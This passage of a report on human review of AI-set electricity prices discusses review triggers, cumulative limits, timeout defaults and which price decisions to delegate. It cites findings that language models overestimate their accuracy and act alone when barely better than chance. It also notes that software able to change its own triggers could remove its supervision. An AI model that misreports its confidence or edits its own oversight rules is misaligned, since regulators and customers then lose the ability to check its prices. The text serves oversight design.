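Saketos and colleagues also point out that the software can't learn from cases it handles alone, because nobody finds out whether it was right. A few good early results can make it look more reliable than it is. It then refers fewer cases, so fewer of its mistakes are found. Their algorithm therefore assumes the lowest accuracy plausible given the reviews so far. A utility could also have someone check a small random sample of the prices that its trigger didn't flag. This would take time and find few errors, but it is the most direct way to learn what the trigger misses.

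### What should set off a review

Ideally, a trigger would select the prices with the highest p × d × L. Nobody knows those numbers for a new price, so companies and regulators use signs that are easier to measure.

| Trigger | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the change | Sudden jumps, such as a misplaced decimal point | Prices that should have moved but didn't |
| Effect on the total bill | Increases that customers may struggle to pay | Large errors in a small part of the bill |
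| Number of customers | Small errors that add up to large sums | Serious harm to a few people |
| Model uncertainty | Cases in which the software lacks good data | Errors the software makes confidently |
| New conditions | Failures after an update or an unusual event | Old errors in familiar conditions |
| Reversibility | Harm that a refund can't repair | Refundable errors that nobody notices |

The first two triggers can produce different results for the same price. Harrow Vale's proposed fuel charge rises by 30%, from 4.0 to 5.2 cents per kWh. But customers also pay 10 cents per kWh for everything else, so the total bill rises by only 8.6%, from $98.00 to $106.40. A 10% limit on the fuel charge would flag the double-counted contract, but a 10% limit on the bill would not. The limit on the bill is better at screening out trivial changes, such as a minor charge doubling from 0.1 to 0.2 cents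 per kWh, which adds only 70 cents to the household's monthly bill.

Ontario uses a total-bill trigger. Under the Ontario Energy Board's *Filing Requirements* (2025), a local network company that applies for new rates must file a mitigation plan if the total bill would rise by more than 10% for any class of customer. The calculation holds the price of the electricity itself constant to isolate the effect of the company's proposal. The threshold dates from 2000, and the Ontario Energy Board has called it "soft" because a company must consider reducing the increase but doesn't have to reduce it. The trigger therefore requires an additional explanation in a case the regulator is already reviewing.

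A threshold can also keep small costs away from reviewers without adding them to bills. Under the AER's *Attachment 12* (2026), five electricity networks in the Australian state of Victoria can ask to pass on unexpected metering costs only if these exceed 1% of yearly metering revenue. Customers don't pay for smaller unexpected costs through this route, whereas India's surcharge rule puts smaller changes straight onto bills.

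The number of customers is a good guide to the money at stake. An error of one cent per kWh would cost Harrow Vale's 500,000 households $3.5 million a month, but 200 households only $1,400. A trigger based on this number alone would miss a price change affecting a small group of people who depend on electric medical equipment.

Software can find some errors without a person. In May 2026, while answering the AER's questions before approval, the Victorian network company AusNet Services corrected the sign of a price meant to reward households for exporting power. A positive number would have meant a charge instead of a payment, and a program can check for that. In April, the AER had approved an off-peak price of 0.8856 cents per kWh on one of the network company Ausgrid's tariffs for energy storage, when the correct price was zero. The error never reached Ausgrid's billing system, so no customer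 paid the wrong price. Both cases involve ordinary pricing spreadsheets and provide little evidence about AI, but simple automatic checks would leave reviewers more time for errors that require judgement.

An AI model's estimate of its own uncertainty may be an unreliable trigger for approval, even though it seems the most natural one. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on tasks such as predicting hotel cancellations and loan decisions. In 66% of the combinations of model and condition, the model overestimated its accuracy. The models also differed greatly in when they acted without help. Some tended to act with only slightly better than an even chance of being right, while others usually asked for help even when they were over 90% accurate.

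Training helped one model a great deal. After it learned to calculate the expected cost of an error, it made the right choice almost every time if it was told how accurate its prediction was likely to be. Without that information, it made up an estimate and chose correctly about 84% of the time. A utility could estimate the accuracy from its record of past forecasts and give it to the model.

Another approach is to generate several answers and measure how often they agree. This could reveal a forecast that depends on shaky assumptions, but like a second forecast, it would miss an error in data that all the answers use.

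A company can require approval under new conditions without relying on the software's own estimate. Frontier Economics suggests reviewing an AI system again after a major model update, a change in its permissions or unusual trading behaviour. A utility could also send prices to a person for approval when gas costs move outside the range in the model's training data. Australia's $200 million pricing fault followed an update that was supposed to affect only speed, so a company shouldn't exempt updates from review because it considers them harmless.

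Companies can combine several triggers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an AI agent consult a person when its chance of success is too low, the action can't be undone or the cost exceeds a set limit. Because any one of these is enough, the rule covers more kinds of error but also produces more false positives. Requiring two signs at once, as Australia's test does with changes in price and flow, produces fewer false positives but covers fewer kinds of error. When errors are rare, even a slightly looser trigger can create a lot of work. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review of AI in medical laboratories, therefore recommends reporting the number of alerts and the time staff spend on them alongside accuracy.

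### Small changes that add up

A limit on each price increase doesn't limit the total increase. If software may raise a price by 2% a month without approval, twelve monthly rises compound to 26.8%. Harrow Vale's fuel charge would go from 4.0 to about 5.07 cents without any review.

*Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem using the example of a purchasing agent that may spend up to $100 at a time and $250 a day. Three $90 purchases in one day are each within the first limit, but their $270 total exceeds the second. Checking each purchase more accurately wouldn't help, because none of them is wrong on its own.

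The solution is to check the running total. If the same software could raise the fuel charge by no more than 10% over any twelve months without approval, its first four rises would go through, adding 8.2%. The fifth would bring the total to 10.4%, so a person would have to review it. The limit should cover the twelve months up to each change, not a calendar year. Otherwise, the software could add 10% in December and another 10% in January, for a total of 21% within weeks.

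A moving limit still allows a rise of just under 10% every year. To catch these repeated rises, the company can also compare each new price with the last one a person approved, so that the allowance resets only after a review.

The order of the checks matters too. In another example from Kurady and colleagues, an insurer must refer any customer with more than $250,000 in past losses to a manager. The software checks a total of $210,000 and lets the application through. A later document raises the total to $285,000, but the software doesn't check it again. A utility could make the same error with a household bill if it checked the fuel charge and then added a separate surcharge. It should calculate the total bill just before the new prices take effect.

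Two programs can also use the same allowance at once. If 3% remains under the limit, one program might add 2% to the fuel charge while another adds 2% to the network charge. Each increase would pass the check, but together they would exceed the limit. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment system for AI agents, prevents this with daily, weekly and monthly totals that include money already set aside for pending payments. It checks the limit and reserves the amount in a single step, so no other request can come in between.

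The AER limits yearly growth in Victoria's metering charges to two percentage points above inflation, less an adjustment that it sets for each company. The limit protects customers from price movements well above the average. But the AER has found a problem with similar limits on network charges elsewhere in Australia. When a large customer starts using much more electricity, the revenue from that customer's tariff may exceed the limit even if the price hasn't risen. As of April 2026, the AER hadn't decided how to deal with this. For household prices, one way to avoid the problem is to calculate the bill for a fixed amount of electricity, as Ontario does with 750 kWh a month.

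### If nobody decides in time

A timeout default can accept the proposed price, keep the old one or set a capped price in between. The table shows what each choice would cost per month at Harrow Vale. The cap limits any rise in the fuel charge to 5%, or 4.2 cents, and doesn't restrict price cuts.

| Proposal (old price: 4.0 cents) | Accept it | Keep the old price | Use the capped price |
|---|---|---|---|
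| 5.2 cents, but 4.4 is correct | Customers overpay $2.8 million | Company is short $1.4 million | Company is short $0.7 million |
| 5.2 cents, which is correct | No loss | Company is short $4.2 million | Company is short $3.5 million |
| 3.6 cents, which is correct | No loss | Customers overpay $1.4 million | No loss |

Accepting the price is best on average if nearly all proposals are correct. With the fictional costs used earlier and a p of 0.8%, accepting an unreviewed price loses $8,000 on average, while refusing it loses $992,000. Keeping the old price would be the better choice only if a wrong price did more than 124 times as much damage as refusing a correct one. In a general tariff case, where regulators usually cut the request, p is probably much higher, so keeping the old price is easier to justify.

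These averages leave out how people respond to the default. If a proposal takes effect when the deadline passes, a company can gain by filing thousands of pages shortly before a holiday. If the old price stays, a regulator that wants to avoid an unpopular increase can do nothing. The default should therefore disadvantage whoever is most able to cause the delay. If a utility controls the documents, for example, the deadline could be paused until it has answered the analyst's questions.

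Keeping the old price isn't practical in a five-minute market, and in other markets it does the most harm when costs move quickly. The company may run short of money to buy fuel, or customers may keep paying a price based on gas that has since become cheaper. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a design in which an AI agent stops and waits until someone accepts or rejects its plan. If a company used this design for price changes, the old price would stay in place until someone answered, so the company would need a deadline and a second person to contact.

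A capped price limits the damage from a large overcharge and lets part of a justified increase take effect. It fails if the cap stays far below cost for a long time, as Australia's $300 cap did for some generators in 2022. The company can also start proposing a rise at least as large as the cap every time, because it expects to get that much without a review. Counting the capped amount toward the cumulative limit would prevent this. For a monthly fuel charge with a working true-up, a modest cap is probably the best of the three options, because the company can recover a justified shortfall later and customers never pay the full overcharge.

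### Sorting price decisions

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends sorting an AI agent's actions by how much damage they could do and whether they can be undone. The system blocks dangerous actions, carries out low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. This is meant to avoid irreversible damage and approval fatigue. The table below applies the idea to electricity prices and adds a category for changes within limits. The table is an inference from the sources and does not describe existing law.

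| Price decision | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Updating a charge for inflation by an approved formula | Automatic | Anyone can repeat the calculation. Ontario already updates its charge for attaching cables to electricity poles this way, without a hearing. |
| Calculating a five-minute wholesale price | Automatic, with a short check for bad data | The grid needs the price at once, and a full review would finish after customers had used the power. |
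| Changing a battery's or power station's bid | Automatic within limits | There are too many bids to read, but limits on price and quantity can block absurd ones, and staff can use a stop function. |
| Setting a half-hourly household price | Automatic within limits | The customer has agreed to the formula, and a cap limits the harm from an extreme price. |
| Making a small change to a fuel charge | Automatic within limits | A true-up can correct the error, and a cumulative limit stops small rises from adding up. |
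| Making a large change to a fuel charge, or any change just after a major model update | Prior approval | An error is more likely or more expensive, and there is time to check the contracts. |
| Setting a general tariff | Prior approval | It affects every customer for a year or more, and other parties can test the company's costs. |
| Introducing a new pricing formula or a model that sets personal prices | Prior approval | One mistake would affect every later price, and each price might look normal on its own. |
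| Moving a customer who depends on medical equipment to a variable price | Not delegated to software | A refund can't repair an injury, and someone needs to ask whether the customer can cope with the highest price. |
| Overriding market prices in an emergency | Not delegated to software | The program may misread a blackout as low demand. The order should expire unless a person renews it. |
| Choosing the triggers, limits and timeout default | Not delegated to software | Software that could change these rules could remove its own supervision. |
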